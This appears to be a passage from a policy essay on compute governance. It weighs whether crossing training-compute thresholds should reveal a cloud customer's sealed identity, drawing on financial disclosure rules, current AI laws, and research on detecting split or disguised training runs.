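The researchers found no evidence that short sellers avoided disclosure because they were worried about higher borrowing fees, lenders recalling the shares, or short squeezes, in which a rising price forces short sellers to buy shares back at a loss. Their tests suggest that the investors had a general policy of secrecy, because they didn't want competitors to work out profitable strategies from their trades. An AI developer that has found a more efficient way to train models would have much the same reason to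 hide the size and timing of a training run.

Avoidance also hurt other investors. If short sellers who think a share is overpriced stop selling at 0.5 percent, its price may stay too high for longer. Jank and colleagues found that shares where the disclosure line may have held short sellers back went on to return 1.0 to 1.4 percent a month less than expected. They used placebo tests, which look for a similar effect where the rule should not produce one, and concluded that the line was the cause. Similarly, a compute disclosure rule might lead a harmless developer to train a smaller model than it would like, or to move to a country with no such rule.

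The study may overstate how hard compute customers would try to avoid unmasking. The investors just below 0.5 percent had already given their names to the regulator and were avoiding publication. Unmasking a compute customer to one office is more like that confidential report to the regulator, so U should be lower if the customer trusts the office to keep the name secret. Britain, which inherited the EU rules, legislated in 2025 to replace public names with anonymous totals for each company, though its regulator will still receive the names.

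The confidential stage also made the avoidance visible, because the public data showed nothing below 0.5 percent. A compute regulator would likewise need pseudonymous reports on runs well below the level that triggers unmasking. Without them, it could not detect customers clustering just under that level.

### Naming the owner of a futures account

A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something, such as oil or wheat, at a set price on a later date. US regulators had long required brokers to identify traders who held large positions at the end of the day. A fast trader can buy and sell thousands of contracts during the day and finish with none, so this rule could miss some of the most active accounts. In 2013 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates these markets, added a reporting threshold based on trading volume.

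If an account trades 50 or more contracts in one product on one exchange in a single day, the firm that clears its trades must send the CFTC a form identifying the people who own and control the account. The count includes purchases and sales across all delivery dates, so a trader can't stay below the threshold by spreading trades across delivery months. The threshold caught many small accounts. CFTC staff later eased the burden by saying they would not pursue firms for leaving out accounts that traded fewer than 250 contracts.

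The names go to the regulator and not to other traders, so an honest trader loses little by crossing the threshold. Someone planning to manipulate prices still has a reason to stay below it, and can do so by spreading trades over many days, because the count restarts daily. An account that trades 49 contracts every day never reaches the threshold, although it trades more than 12,000 contracts in a year. The cash rule also restarts each day and has the same weakness, which a count of operations over a whole training run avoids.

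The rule also covers accounts that pool several customers' trades under one intermediary's name. The CFTC can require the intermediary to identify the customers whose trades reach the threshold, and can keep asking until it finds the owner. A compute rule could require the same of resellers.

### What carries over to compute

The most obvious difference between cash reporting and a compute trigger is scale. About 335,000 financial institutions and other filers send reports to FinCEN, while fewer than ten providers may be able to host frontier training. A regulator could have someone study every customer that crossed a high compute line, so the cash system's huge volume of unread reports isn't a strong argument against a compute trigger. That person could also review each case before releasing the name, so the smaller scale isn't a reason to make the trigger automatic.

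A trigger's error rate is also hard to measure when there are few customers. GAO could measure how investigators use cash reports because there were 167 million of them. With 50 customers, a trigger that wrongly fires on 2 percent of them each year will expose about one harmless customer a year, and one that wrongly fires on 4 percent will expose about two. It could take many years to tell those error rates apart. Drafters would have to estimate the rate in advance, perhaps by running the trigger on past pseudonymous reports without opening any files.

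Each training run is also much larger than a cash deposit and harder to divide. Someone with $30,000 can split it among three banks in an afternoon. A developer that splits a run between providers has to coordinate thousands of chips over slower connections, which makes A larger, though how much larger depends on the training method. Making the run slightly smaller is still easy, so a compute threshold has to be low enough that a customer who stays below it gives up something that matters.

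Compute use is easier to meter than cash. A bank has to work out whether several people bringing in cash are acting for the same customer, and banks disagree about how. Some told GAO that they record the identity of everyone who brings in cash, in case the day's total later passes $10,000, while others start at $500 or wait until a transaction exceeds $10,000. Compute providers' billing records already count chip-hours exactly, though the scheme still needs verified identities and shared codes to tell whose chip-hours they are.

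A fixed compute threshold would go out of date faster than the $10,000 cash threshold did. Inflation took half a century to reduce the real value of $10,000 to about a seventh. As chips become cheaper, more harmless customers will be able to afford runs above the compute threshold and could be wrongly unmasked. Better training methods, meanwhile, let a customer of concern build the same model with fewer operations, so the run can stay below the threshold. Egan and Heim recommend that the government periodically reassess the threshold with industry to keep up with training efficiency. An automatic trigger would need a rule that sets the date and method of each reassessment in advance.

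## Should crossing a higher compute threshold reveal the customer?

A compute trigger could have two stages, like the EU's rule for short sellers. Providers would report a run under a code once it passed one threshold, and the escrow holder would release the customer's name if the run passed a higher one. This trigger needs less judgment than one based on a dangerous capability or an incident, but it measures the size of a run, not its purpose.

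### How a provider counts operations

A provider estimates operations by multiplying the number of chips by their rated speed, the running time, and their utilization (the share of the rated speed they achieve). At 40 percent utilization, customer 4417's 10,000 H100s reach 10²⁵ operations in 29 days and 10²⁶ in 289 days.

The provider knows the number of chips and the time from its bills, but the chips' speed and utilization are harder to determine. Nvidia rates the H100 at about 990 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers, a common format for training, and twice that with 8-bit numbers. A provider that can't see the customer's code may not know which format the code uses. Utilization also varies. At 50 percent utilization, customer 4417 would reach 10²⁵ operations on day 24, and at 30 percent, on day 39.

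A rule could settle this in advance by assuming 16-bit numbers and 40 percent utilization for everyone. The trigger would then be a count of chip-hours, because 10²⁵ operations would always equal about 6.9 million H100-hours. An unusually efficient developer could get more training done before the trigger fired, but nobody could argue about utilization when a name was due for release.

### The lines in current law

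The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, roughly a risk of serious large-scale harm, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing this threshold or of learning that it will. The developer must then test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents, unless it persuades the Commission that the model doesn't pose systemic risk. The Commission must also publish a list of the models with systemic risk.

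California's threshold is ten times higher. Its frontier AI law, SB 53, covers anyone who has trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the National Law Review. The heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The count includes later fine-tuning (further training that adapts an existing model), reinforcement learning and other major changes, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). New York and Illinois have also passed frontier AI laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes alongside California's.

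All these laws require developers to identify themselves. They show which compute thresholds lawmakers have chosen, but nobody has used those thresholds to decide when to open a sealed record of a customer's identity.

### The US rule on remote access

The US government set another kind of threshold in November 2026. It had long held that renting out computing power was not an export. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, traces this position to a 2009 advisory opinion that the Bureau of Industry and Security reaffirmed in 2014. Under that interpretation, a Chinese company could rent chips in a third country even if shipping the same chips to China would have required a license.

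An exporter now needs a license to supply advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if it knows that the data center will provide more than 12,000,000 TPP to certain foreign companies. These companies have their headquarters or ultimate parent company in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Data centers that already served such customers have 90 days to get a license.

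Total processing performance (TPP) is the US export-control measure of a chip's speed. It is the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. For an H100 that is 990 × 16, or about 15,800. Using 8-bit numbers gives the same answer, because the chip is twice as fast but each number is half as long. The line is therefore about 760 H100s. It would take 572 chips at 21,000 TPP, the ceiling that the Federal Register (2026) gives for case-by-case review of chip exports to China.

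| Line | What it measures | Time for 10,000 H100s to reach it | Time for 760 H100s to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, 10²⁵ operations | Total work | 29 days | Just over a year |
| California, 10²⁶ operations | Total work | 289 days | More than ten years |
| US remote access, 12,000,000 TPP | Capacity at one time | None | None |

The remote-access threshold is far lower than the other two for anyone who rents for only a few months. It also doesn't depend on how long the rental lasts. A customer that rents 760 chips for a weekend counts as using as much capacity as one that rents them for a year, though the weekend customer does less than 1 percent of the work.

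A provider can't stay under the threshold by splitting its chips between linked data centers. Morrison Foerster explains that the rule adds up the computing power of "linked data centers", which share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. Suppose a provider rents Chinese companies 400 H100s in Malaysia and another 400 in Singapore. Each site provides about 6.3 million TPP, but if the sites are linked, the total is about 12.7 million. It is less clear whether the rule also adds up the computing power of unrelated customers. Morrison Foerster describes a limit on computing power for "companies", while Wiley refers to "an entity". If the limit applies to customers' combined computing power, eight Chinese start-ups with 100 H100s each would put a data center over the threshold, although none of them could train a large model quickly.

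The license requirement also depends on "knowledge" at the time of the transaction. In US export law, this includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer that awareness when someone deliberately avoids finding out. This standard makes sense for a rule that punishes careless exporters, but it would make a poor automatic trigger because two suppliers with identical customers could get different results depending on what each had heard.

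*US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) also reports an exemption for recommendation systems used by online shops and social media companies. To apply the exemption, somebody has to know what the customer's software does, which providers usually can't see.

This licensing rule controls whether a supplier may provide the chips, not when it must reveal a customer's identity. To follow the rule, a supplier must find out where its customers' parent companies are headquartered, which is closer to checking a customer against a list than to measuring a training run. But the rule shows that a government is willing to regulate based on chip capacity, which a provider can count before any training starts.

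### Who trains above the lines

A compute trigger applies to every customer above the threshold, so how over-inclusive it is depends on who trains at that scale. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, has identified 33 publicly known models that probably took at least 10²⁵ operations to train. They come from 12 developers, including Google, OpenAI, Huawei, the French company Mistral and the Saudi oil company Aramco. Only two models, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, have estimates above 10²⁶, and Epoch AI labels the Claude estimate speculative. The list seems to date from mid-2025, so the numbers must be higher now. In a later dataset, Epoch AI estimates that the largest run it knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations.

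Most of the 33 are commercial chatbots, and three are video generators. If all 12 developers had rented their chips under codes, a trigger meant to find companies under US export restrictions would have revealed all 12, though only Huawei and the Chinese developer Zhipu are on the US Entity List. Checking customers against the list would have found the same two without exposing the other ten.

A regulator might instead want to know who is building the most powerful models, whatever their intentions. Revealing a customer above the threshold would then never be wrongful. But there would be little reason to give these customers a code, since the regulator could require names from anyone planning a run that large. The trigger would matter only for runs that grew larger than planned.

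Epoch AI's list doesn't show how many customers of concern there are. It includes only publicly known models, so it leaves out the secret runs that a regulator would most want to find. It also counts models rather than customers, and several of the developers own their data centers.

The number of large runs is growing quickly. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecasts about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ operations by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030, with low and high scenarios of 61 and 528 for 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts between 103 and 306 models above the EU's threshold by the end of 2028.

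If each developer trains about three models, as on Epoch AI's list, 235 models would come from roughly 80 developers. A trigger at 10²⁶ operations would then expose about 79 harmless developers for every front it found, a worse ratio than under the 10,000-chip rule. Cost won't limit the number of developers for long. At an assumed price of $2 per H100-hour, 10²⁶ operations cost about $140 million and 10²⁵ about $14 million, which many start-ups can raise.

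### When too few customers share the code

Raising the threshold would spare most of these developers, but it would make the codes less useful, because a code hides a customer only among the others who might plausibly have it.

Suppose 12 developers could have started a particular run. The pseudonymous report gives the type of chip, and only six of the 12 use that type. The data center is in a country where only three of those six rent computing capacity. One of the three announced a big computing contract the month before. The regulator can now identify the likely developer without opening the file.

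If each clue rules out half of the remaining candidates, picking one customer out of N takes about log₂ N clues. That is fewer than four clues for 12 customers. Epoch AI counted at least 324 models above 10²³ operations in 2025, and singling out one of 324 takes more than eight. These figures are rough because real clues overlap and some customers are easier to recognize than others, but a code clearly protects customers much better at the lower threshold.

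The regulator can also work by elimination. If it can match 11 of the 12 codes to well-known developers, the last one belongs to somebody it doesn't recognize. An unexplained frontier run is a good reason to look closer, and the regulator can flag it while the customer's name is still sealed.

This weakens the case for automatically revealing the customer's identity at a very high compute threshold, since well-known developers are easy to identify anyway and an unknown one already stands out. Revealing the identity would still matter for formal action, which requires a confirmed legal name rather than a guess.

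### How a dangerous model can stay below

The dangerous models that a compute threshold misses are harder to count than the customers it wrongfully unmasks, because nobody has a list of the dangerous models that came from small runs. There are at least four ways to build a capable model without renting much compute, and none requires splitting a run between providers.

One way to stay below a compute threshold is to wait. Suppose better methods cut the operations needed to train a given model by two-thirds every year. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations in 2026 would take 3.3 × 10²⁵ in 2027, 1.1 × 10²⁵ in 2028 and 3.7 × 10²⁴ in 2029. A front willing to be three years behind would then stay below both the EU's and California's thresholds.

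It might not catch up quite that fast, because many improvements help large runs more than small ones. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) uses invented numbers to show how a new model design might make training 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵ operations but only 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰. Davidson is discussing whether AI could rapidly speed up its own development, but the same point applies to thresholds. Someone training just below the threshold would get nearly all of the benefit that the largest developers get, while someone training far below it may get only part.

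A customer can also build on compute that somebody else paid for. In distillation, the customer trains a small model to imitate the answers of a large one. Training the large model may have taken 10²⁶ operations, but the provider's records cover only the small run.

Fine-tuning an open model, whose weights anyone can download, is easier still. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's Llama 3.1-405B took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train. If customer 4417 used 1 percent as many operations to adapt the model for cyberattacks, its 10,000 chips would finish in about 26 hours.

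California's count includes the original training run. A trigger that used the same count might close this gap, but it would also reveal the identity of a hospital that downloaded a very large model and spent an afternoon training it to summarize medical records. The provider couldn't apply the count unless it knew which model the customer had loaded. Under 2025 European Commission guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally takes on its developer's duties only after using more than a third of the original compute. For Llama 3.1-405B, that threshold is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations, far more than the 26-hour job would use.

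The fourth way is to use compute outside pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. Developers now also use a lot of compute for reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for succeeding, and for letting the finished model reason longer before it answers. California's definition covers reinforcement learning. Longer reasoning is not training, so it would not count toward either legal threshold, even if it made a modest model much more capable.

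A provider may have trouble telling these uses apart. Customer 4417 could rent its 10,000 chips for a year only to run a public chatbot. If the provider assumed 40 percent utilization, it would estimate 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations from the bill, and the trigger would reveal the customer's identity. The provider might be able to tell the difference from network traffic and power use, but this is harder with reinforcement learning, because the model spends much of its training generating answers, as it would when serving the public.

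### A first filter

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that compute is nonetheless the most suitable first filter for finding models that need oversight. It correlates with what models can do, developers can estimate it before training begins, and outsiders can verify it. Other measures do worse on at least some of these points. For example, a model's abilities can't be tested until the model exists. But Heim and Koessler don't think compute alone should determine which safety measures a developer has to take. They think crossing the threshold should lead to notification and closer study, and any further steps should depend on what that study finds.

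In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) doubts that a fixed compute threshold is much use even as a filter. Small models have repeatedly outperformed much larger ones, and techniques applied after training can improve a model a great deal with little extra compute. Hooker concludes that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and recommends that regulators who use thresholds anyway adjust them as the field changes and combine them with other measures of risk.

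Both sides accept that compute is an imperfect measure, but they disagree about how much to rest on it. Unmasking is hard to place in that disagreement. Giving one office a customer's name is roughly what a notification rule does, and Heim and Koessler support such rules. But a disclosed name can't be taken back the way a request for unnecessary tests can. Pseudonymous reporting also already does the filtering, so a second, higher threshold has to justify exposing the customer as well, and Hooker's objections carry more weight against it.

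More recent proposals tend to combine compute with other criteria. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) warns that definitions based on operations might not last, because new model designs need less compute to train. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it called 10²⁶ operations an acceptable starting point that could miss some powerful models. In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) proposed a lower threshold of 10²⁵, but only for developers that also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the company wants a review at least once a year and an eventual move to thresholds based on capability.

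Anthropic's financial test would be a mistake in an unmasking trigger, though it is sensible in a law that imposes expensive duties, where it spares small companies. A front for a sanctioned laboratory may have no revenue and can hide its research budget, so the test would exempt the obscure customers the regulator knows least about and mostly unmask well-known companies.

### Fixed, indexed and relative thresholds

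Almost everyone in this debate expects the threshold to change, but there are good arguments both for raising it and for lowering it. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute has been growing about fivefold a year. At that rate, a threshold of 10²⁶ operations in 2026 would have to rise to 2.5 × 10²⁷ by 2028 to keep covering only the largest runs. But if methods improve at the rate assumed earlier, it would have to fall to about 1.1 × 10²⁵ over the same period to keep covering every model as capable as one that took 10²⁶ operations in 2026. The two thresholds would then differ by a factor of more than 200.

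A fixed threshold gets worse in both respects every year. Its advantage is that everyone knows what it is.

An indexed threshold moves by a formula that the drafters write in advance, such as doubling every January. A customer can still look up the number that will apply to its run, and no official has any discretion. The drafters have to decide whether to target the largest runs or a particular level of capability, because that determines whether the number goes up or down. They also have to guess the rate of progress, and if they guess wrong, the threshold will move away from the runs they meant to cover.

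A relative threshold rises with the compute of the largest run so far. In Epoch AI's middle forecast, only 11 notable models in 2030 use more than a tenth of the largest run's compute, while the cumulative number above 10²⁶ FLOP reaches 235. A relative threshold would therefore keep the number of customers revealed each year fairly steady.

It would also let one developer suddenly change which other runs are above the threshold. Before xAI released Grok-3 in February 2025, the largest run with a figure on Epoch AI's list was Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at 5 × 10²⁵ operations. A threshold at a tenth of the largest run would have been 5 × 10²⁴, and Grok-3 would have raised it to 4.6 × 10²⁵. Customer 4417's 100-day run, at 3.5 × 10²⁵, would have been well above the threshold before Grok-3's release and below it afterward.

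Someone also has to know the size of the largest run. When developers reveal too little, Epoch AI estimates compute from a model's test scores, and in its own checks these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. A regulator that received pseudonymous reports would have better figures for runs on rented compute. It could announce a new threshold every quarter, but it would also need reports from developers that have their own data centers.

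The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page lists criteria the department must consider when it reviews the state's definitions, and these are also helpful for choosing among the thresholds. They include whether people can tell before training that the law will apply to them, how simple this is to work out, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Fixed and indexed thresholds do well on all three, but a relative threshold does badly on the first because a customer can't know what its rivals are about to train.

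The department's first recommendations are due to the legislature by January 1, 2027, and then every year, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. The legislature can ignore them. The $10,000 threshold for cash reports shows how long a threshold can stay the same when changing it requires a new decision. An indexed threshold avoids this problem because it changes unless somebody intervenes. Any correction to the formula should apply only to runs that haven't started, so that customers keep their advance warning.

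### When to release the name

The escrow holder could release customer 4417's name when the customer reserves its chips (before day 1), when the run crosses a threshold of 10²⁵ operations (day 29), or when the run ends (day 100).

Releasing the customer's name when it reserves the chips gives the regulator the most time, and the contract already shows that the run could reach about 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations. But if customer 4417's software fails and it cancels in the second week, the regulator will have learned the name of a customer that never reached the threshold. The rule would also have to count renewals, because a customer could reserve the chips for 28 days at a time and keep each reservation just under 10²⁵ operations.

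Waiting until training ends to reveal the customer gives the most accurate compute total and avoids identifying customers who stop early. But by then the customer may have copied the weights elsewhere and left. The customer could also delay being identified indefinitely by keeping a small job running and claiming that training wasn't finished.

Revealing the customer's identity when the run crosses the threshold is the best of these options. This trigger depends on work the chips have already done, and it would give the regulator 71 days to act before customer 4417's run ends. The provider would have to update its compute count every day or so, because monthly reports could use up weeks of that time.

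Current laws apply before a training run crosses their compute thresholds. A developer has to notify the European Commission once it knows that its model will pass 10²⁵ operations, and SB 53 covers developers from the time they begin training. These laws can rely on a developer's knowledge of its own plans, but a compute provider has only the contract. A large reservation could still prompt the checker to make sure, before training starts, that the sealed file is complete and identifies the customer's real owners.

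## Can splitting a training run keep the customer below the threshold?

Releasing the name when a run crosses the threshold works only if the records show the training as a single run. A customer could divide the training into several jobs that each stay below the threshold, much as people split cash deposits. Seferis and Fist call this compute structuring and describe three forms. The jobs can run in sequence, with each continuing from the half-trained model that the last one produced. They can also run in parallel, training copies of the same model and exchanging updates. Finally, a customer can disguise training as other work, such as running a chatbot or forecasting the weather.

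Seferis and Fist think providers can probably detect all three. They aim to make a hidden run too slow to be worthwhile rather than impossible. They assume a developer would spend at most about 18 months training a frontier model. If avoiding detection stretches training to three years or more, they count the detection method as a success, because better models would exist by then.

### Sorting the jobs and adding them up

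The method first sorts a customer's jobs and then adds up those that could belong together:

1. The provider asks the customer what each job is for. Any job that the customer declares as training counts as training.
2. For every other job, the provider checks three measurements against fixed limits: total operations, operations per second, and the bandwidth between machines (how much data their links carry each second).
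3. A job above all three limits counts as "training", and a job above one or two counts as "potentially training". A job below all three drops out.
4. Whoever holds the customer's combined records adds up the remaining jobs that ran one after another.
5. For jobs that ran at the same time, the method looks at how much data passed between them. If the amount exceeds a limit, it adds those jobs together too.
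6. Finally, it combines the sequences with the parallel groups. It labels the customer "to-be-inspected" if any total reaches the legal threshold, or if the combined speed is high enough to train a frontier model in less than three to four years.

The sorting is deliberately coarse. Seferis and Fist argue that a customer can add fake traffic or pointless calculations to a training job but can't remove the work that training requires, so a disguised job still exceeds the limits.

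Suppose the legal threshold is 10²⁶ operations and customer 4417 rents H100s from three providers:

| Job | Provider | Days | Chips | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1–100 | 10,000 | 3.5 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | B | 101–180 | 10,000 | 2.8 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 | C | 101–180 | 15,000 | 4.1 × 10²⁵ |

Each provider sees less than half of the computation needed to reach the threshold. Jobs 2 and 3 exchange updates, so the method treats them as one group of 6.9 × 10²⁵ operations. Job 1 came before them, and adding it brings the total to 1.04 × 10²⁶. The customer crosses the threshold on day 176, four days before the jobs end. If a fourth job had run alongside the others without exchanging data with them, the method would not have counted it.

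The first stage's limit on operations has to be much lower than the legal threshold, or that stage would discard the pieces of a split run before anyone added them up. Seferis and Fist suggest screening from 10²⁴ operations when the legal threshold is 10²⁶. To keep every piece below 10²⁴, a customer would have to split a 10²⁶-operation run into more than 100 jobs. On 10,000 H100s, each job would last less than three days, but the provider would still notice its computing speed, which doesn't depend on how long the job lasts.

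Pseudonymous reports would therefore have to start at about 10²⁴ operations, which cost only about $1.4 million at the price assumed earlier. Many harmless customers train at that scale. For example, *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) describes an open research project that began a three-month run in August 2026 and is documenting it publicly. The model uses 23 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) at a time and will train on 18 trillion tokens (fragments of text). At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, the run will take about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations. The regulator would record a run like this under a code, but reaching 10²⁶ operations would take about 40 such runs.

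### Why an alarm should not release the name

Seferis and Fist defend their method by reasoning through the ways a customer might evade it. They didn't test it on a provider's records, and they note that the public datasets of cloud jobs don't resemble frontier training. So nobody knows how often the method would raise a false alarm or miss a split run.

They openly accept false alarms because missing a dangerous run seems much worse to them than an unnecessary inspection. They also expect inspections to be affordable, since so few companies can pay for frontier training. This is reasonable if an alarm only leads to an inspection, but if the alarm automatically released the customer's name, every false alarm would wrongly expose a customer.

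The speed test would probably flag many customers who stay below the threshold, because it can flag a customer by itself, however few operations the customer does in total. Doing 10²⁶ operations in three years takes about 2,600 H100s at 40 percent utilization, so the method would flag anyone who rents more than that for a job that might be training. It would flag a customer that rented 2,700 for a weekend, even though that customer would do less than one five-hundredth of the operations needed to reach the threshold.

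The method also adds up jobs that ran in sequence without checking whether the later ones built on the earlier model. A company that trains a speech model, then a video generator, then a chatbot looks the same as one that trains a single model in three steps. Serving a popular chatbot can also exceed the limits.

Suppose 60 customers rent enough chips to fail the speed test, and two of them are hiding a larger run. If failing the test only flags a customer for inspection, an inspector has 60 cases to look at, but if it automatically reveals the customer's identity, 58 customers are wrongly unmasked.

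An inspector can clear many of those 58 without learning who they are. The inspector could ask, through the provider, what the three jobs were for, and compare the answer with the billing and network records. Egan and Heim suggest that a government team could also investigate and spot-check companies, since few seek this much compute. A trigger would reveal the customer's identity before anyone could make these checks, so signs of structuring should only ever raise a flag.

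If a customer declares several jobs to be parts of one run, the compute trigger could apply to their total, since adding them up requires no guesswork. This rule would be worth having because it would treat an honest customer the same whether it used one provider or three. But it would reveal only honest customers, because a customer that is hiding a run won't declare its parts.

### Telling training from other work

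Better ways of recognizing training would reduce false alarms. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tested software that classifies jobs from nine readings that Nvidia chips already produce, such as power draw, temperature and memory use. None of these reveals the customer's code or data. Over 1,404 test runs, the software classified 98.2 percent of 30-second samples correctly, but it mistook 3.06 percent of the samples from other work for training. A trigger that relied on one sample per customer would wrongly unmask about 31 of every 1,000 customers who weren't training anything.

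A provider could do better by watching a job for weeks, but real jobs are also much larger than the test runs, which used at most eight chips. Disguises made the software less reliable. Rahman and Tajdari designed disguises by studying an earlier version of the software, and an updated version that had not seen those disguises detected between 43 and 87 percent of them. It detected at least 99.6 percent of disguised training that used several chips at once, which is more relevant to large runs.

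Rahman and Tajdari warn that the defense against structuring fails if customers can disguise training as something else. This overstates the problem for Seferis and Fist's version, which keeps any sufficiently large or fast job on the list whatever it looks like. As a result, their version produces false alarms, and a good classifier would be most useful for ruling out chatbots. Rahman and Tajdari's software gives a probability, so someone has to choose the cutoff. They expect a regulator looking for secret training to accept more false alarms than a provider that wants to avoid flagging its customers.

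Both methods assume that the provider reports its readings honestly. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) proposes a power meter outside the operator's control. Chips that train a model together alternate between calculating and exchanging results, typically about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls rhythmically. In simulations, the method detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent for each five-minute observation.

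There are 288 such observations in a day, so a data center that never trained anything would set off about three false alarms daily. Combining a full day's observations cut the false-alarm rate to 0.1 percent and still caught at least 87 percent of runs that used the most effective disguise Kimpson and colleagues found. In small experiments, that disguise increased the compute needed to get the same training result by 93 to 267 percent.

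Kimpson and colleagues used no measurements from a real data center, and other workloads with a similar rhythm also set off the detector. A meter on a whole building could help a regulator catch a provider that falsifies its records, but it can't show which customer is responsible, so the regulator couldn't use it to decide whose name to release.

### Training spread over distant sites

Detecting parallel jobs requires noticing the data that passes between them. Seferis and Fist argue that a training run normally exchanges no data with the outside world, so outside traffic is suspicious. Even if the jobs communicated 1,000 times less than usual, they write, the remaining traffic would be large and come at regular intervals. They admit that the method would fail if the jobs could train with almost no communication, especially if each job could also be small.

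Outside traffic is becoming a weaker sign of evasion because honest developers produce it too. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) reports that OpenAI and Google used several data centers to train GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5. NVIDIA trained a model on about 3,000 chips split between two sites 1,000 kilometers apart, at more than 96 percent of its single-site speed. *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (Shilov, 2026) reports that clusters of more than 100,000 chips are now outgrowing single data centers.

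The traffic between the parts of a split run has also shrunk. The experiments behind Seferis and Fist's argument used models of up to a billion parameters and cut communication about 500-fold. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) trained a 72-billion-parameter model over ordinary internet connections. Participants exchanged updates once every 30 training steps and compressed them more than 146-fold, so they communicated over 4,000 times less than if they had sent full updates at every step. Each compressed update was about 2 gigabytes instead of nearly 300. A provider could lower its limit to catch exchanges like these, but then routine backups and file transfers could exceed it.

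Runs of this kind are still small. The table gives the estimated number of operations for each, based on its parameter and token counts. It includes INTELLECT-1, an earlier run from 2024, for comparison.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Share of 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 0.06% |
| Consilience 40B (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 0.3% |
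| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 0.5% |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 2.6 × 10²² | 0.03% |

Pluralis-8B is smaller than the others, but its contributors mostly used consumer graphics cards. *Agora* (2026), the paper that describes it, reports that 330 machines joined and left over 40 days and together reached 63 percent of the efficiency of an ordinary H100 cluster. A run like that has no single customer to identify, and most of its machines would never appear in a cloud company's records.

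Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that the largest internet-based runs used about 1,000 times less compute than the largest models of the time. Their compute had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold at the frontier, so they would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends continued. Epoch AI doubts this will happen because it thinks volunteers and small companies are unlikely to gather enough chips this decade, even though the technique could work at frontier scale.

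That doubt applies less to structuring, because a rich customer that rents from several cloud companies doesn't have to recruit volunteers. Its main obstacle is wasted compute. Epoch AI cites experiments in which dividing training among eight groups of machines had the same effect as cutting compute by a third. If that held for large models, matching a run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $210 million instead of $140 million. A government-backed front might pay the extra $70 million to keep its name from one office, though a harmless start-up wouldn't.

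In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) concludes that a determined developer could cross the existing legal thresholds with distributed training, though at a steeply rising cost. The estimate extrapolates well beyond the largest published run. Rahman doubts that monitoring internet traffic would catch such a developer, and has more confidence in chip tracking, inspections and whistleblowers.

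Mueller takes the most skeptical view, regarding AI compute as ordinary distributed computing and arguing that governing it would take unrealistic control over computers in general. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) treats this as a serious challenge because large training runs could become much harder to detect within a decade. The objection is weaker against a scheme for rented chips, because each provider still has to count chip-hours to bill the customer, however little the jobs communicate.

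### One code for each customer

With those bills, a regulator can find a split run without looking at traffic, provided it knows which bills belong to the same customer. It could add up all of customer 4417's possible training jobs, whether or not any data passed between them, so splitting the run would not lower the customer's total. But the total would also include unrelated projects. A customer that kept about 7,900 H100s busy for a year would reach 10²⁶ operations even if it trained dozens of small models, which is another reason to treat the total as a flag.

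Without a shared code, the three jobs in the earlier example would have seemed to come from three customers, the largest using 4.1 × 10²⁵ operations. Network traffic might have linked jobs 2 and 3, which ran at the same time. But job 1 had already finished, so the regulator might have found nothing to connect it to the others. Kryś and colleagues also expect parallel structuring to be hard to detect unless providers share information.

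A single code can still fail if one customer poses as two. Egan and Heim would make providers responsible for noticing this among their own customers, which they think providers probably do already to enforce their terms of service. To catch it across providers, the body issuing the codes would have to compare owners. It would need a rule for when two companies count as one customer, and the 25 percent ownership test from the 2024 US proposal would be too broad. If an investment fund owned a quarter of each of four start-ups, the test would treat them as a single customer, and their combined training might cross a threshold that none of them came near. A test based on control would avoid this, but a front company could evade it more easily by finding someone to pose as its owner.

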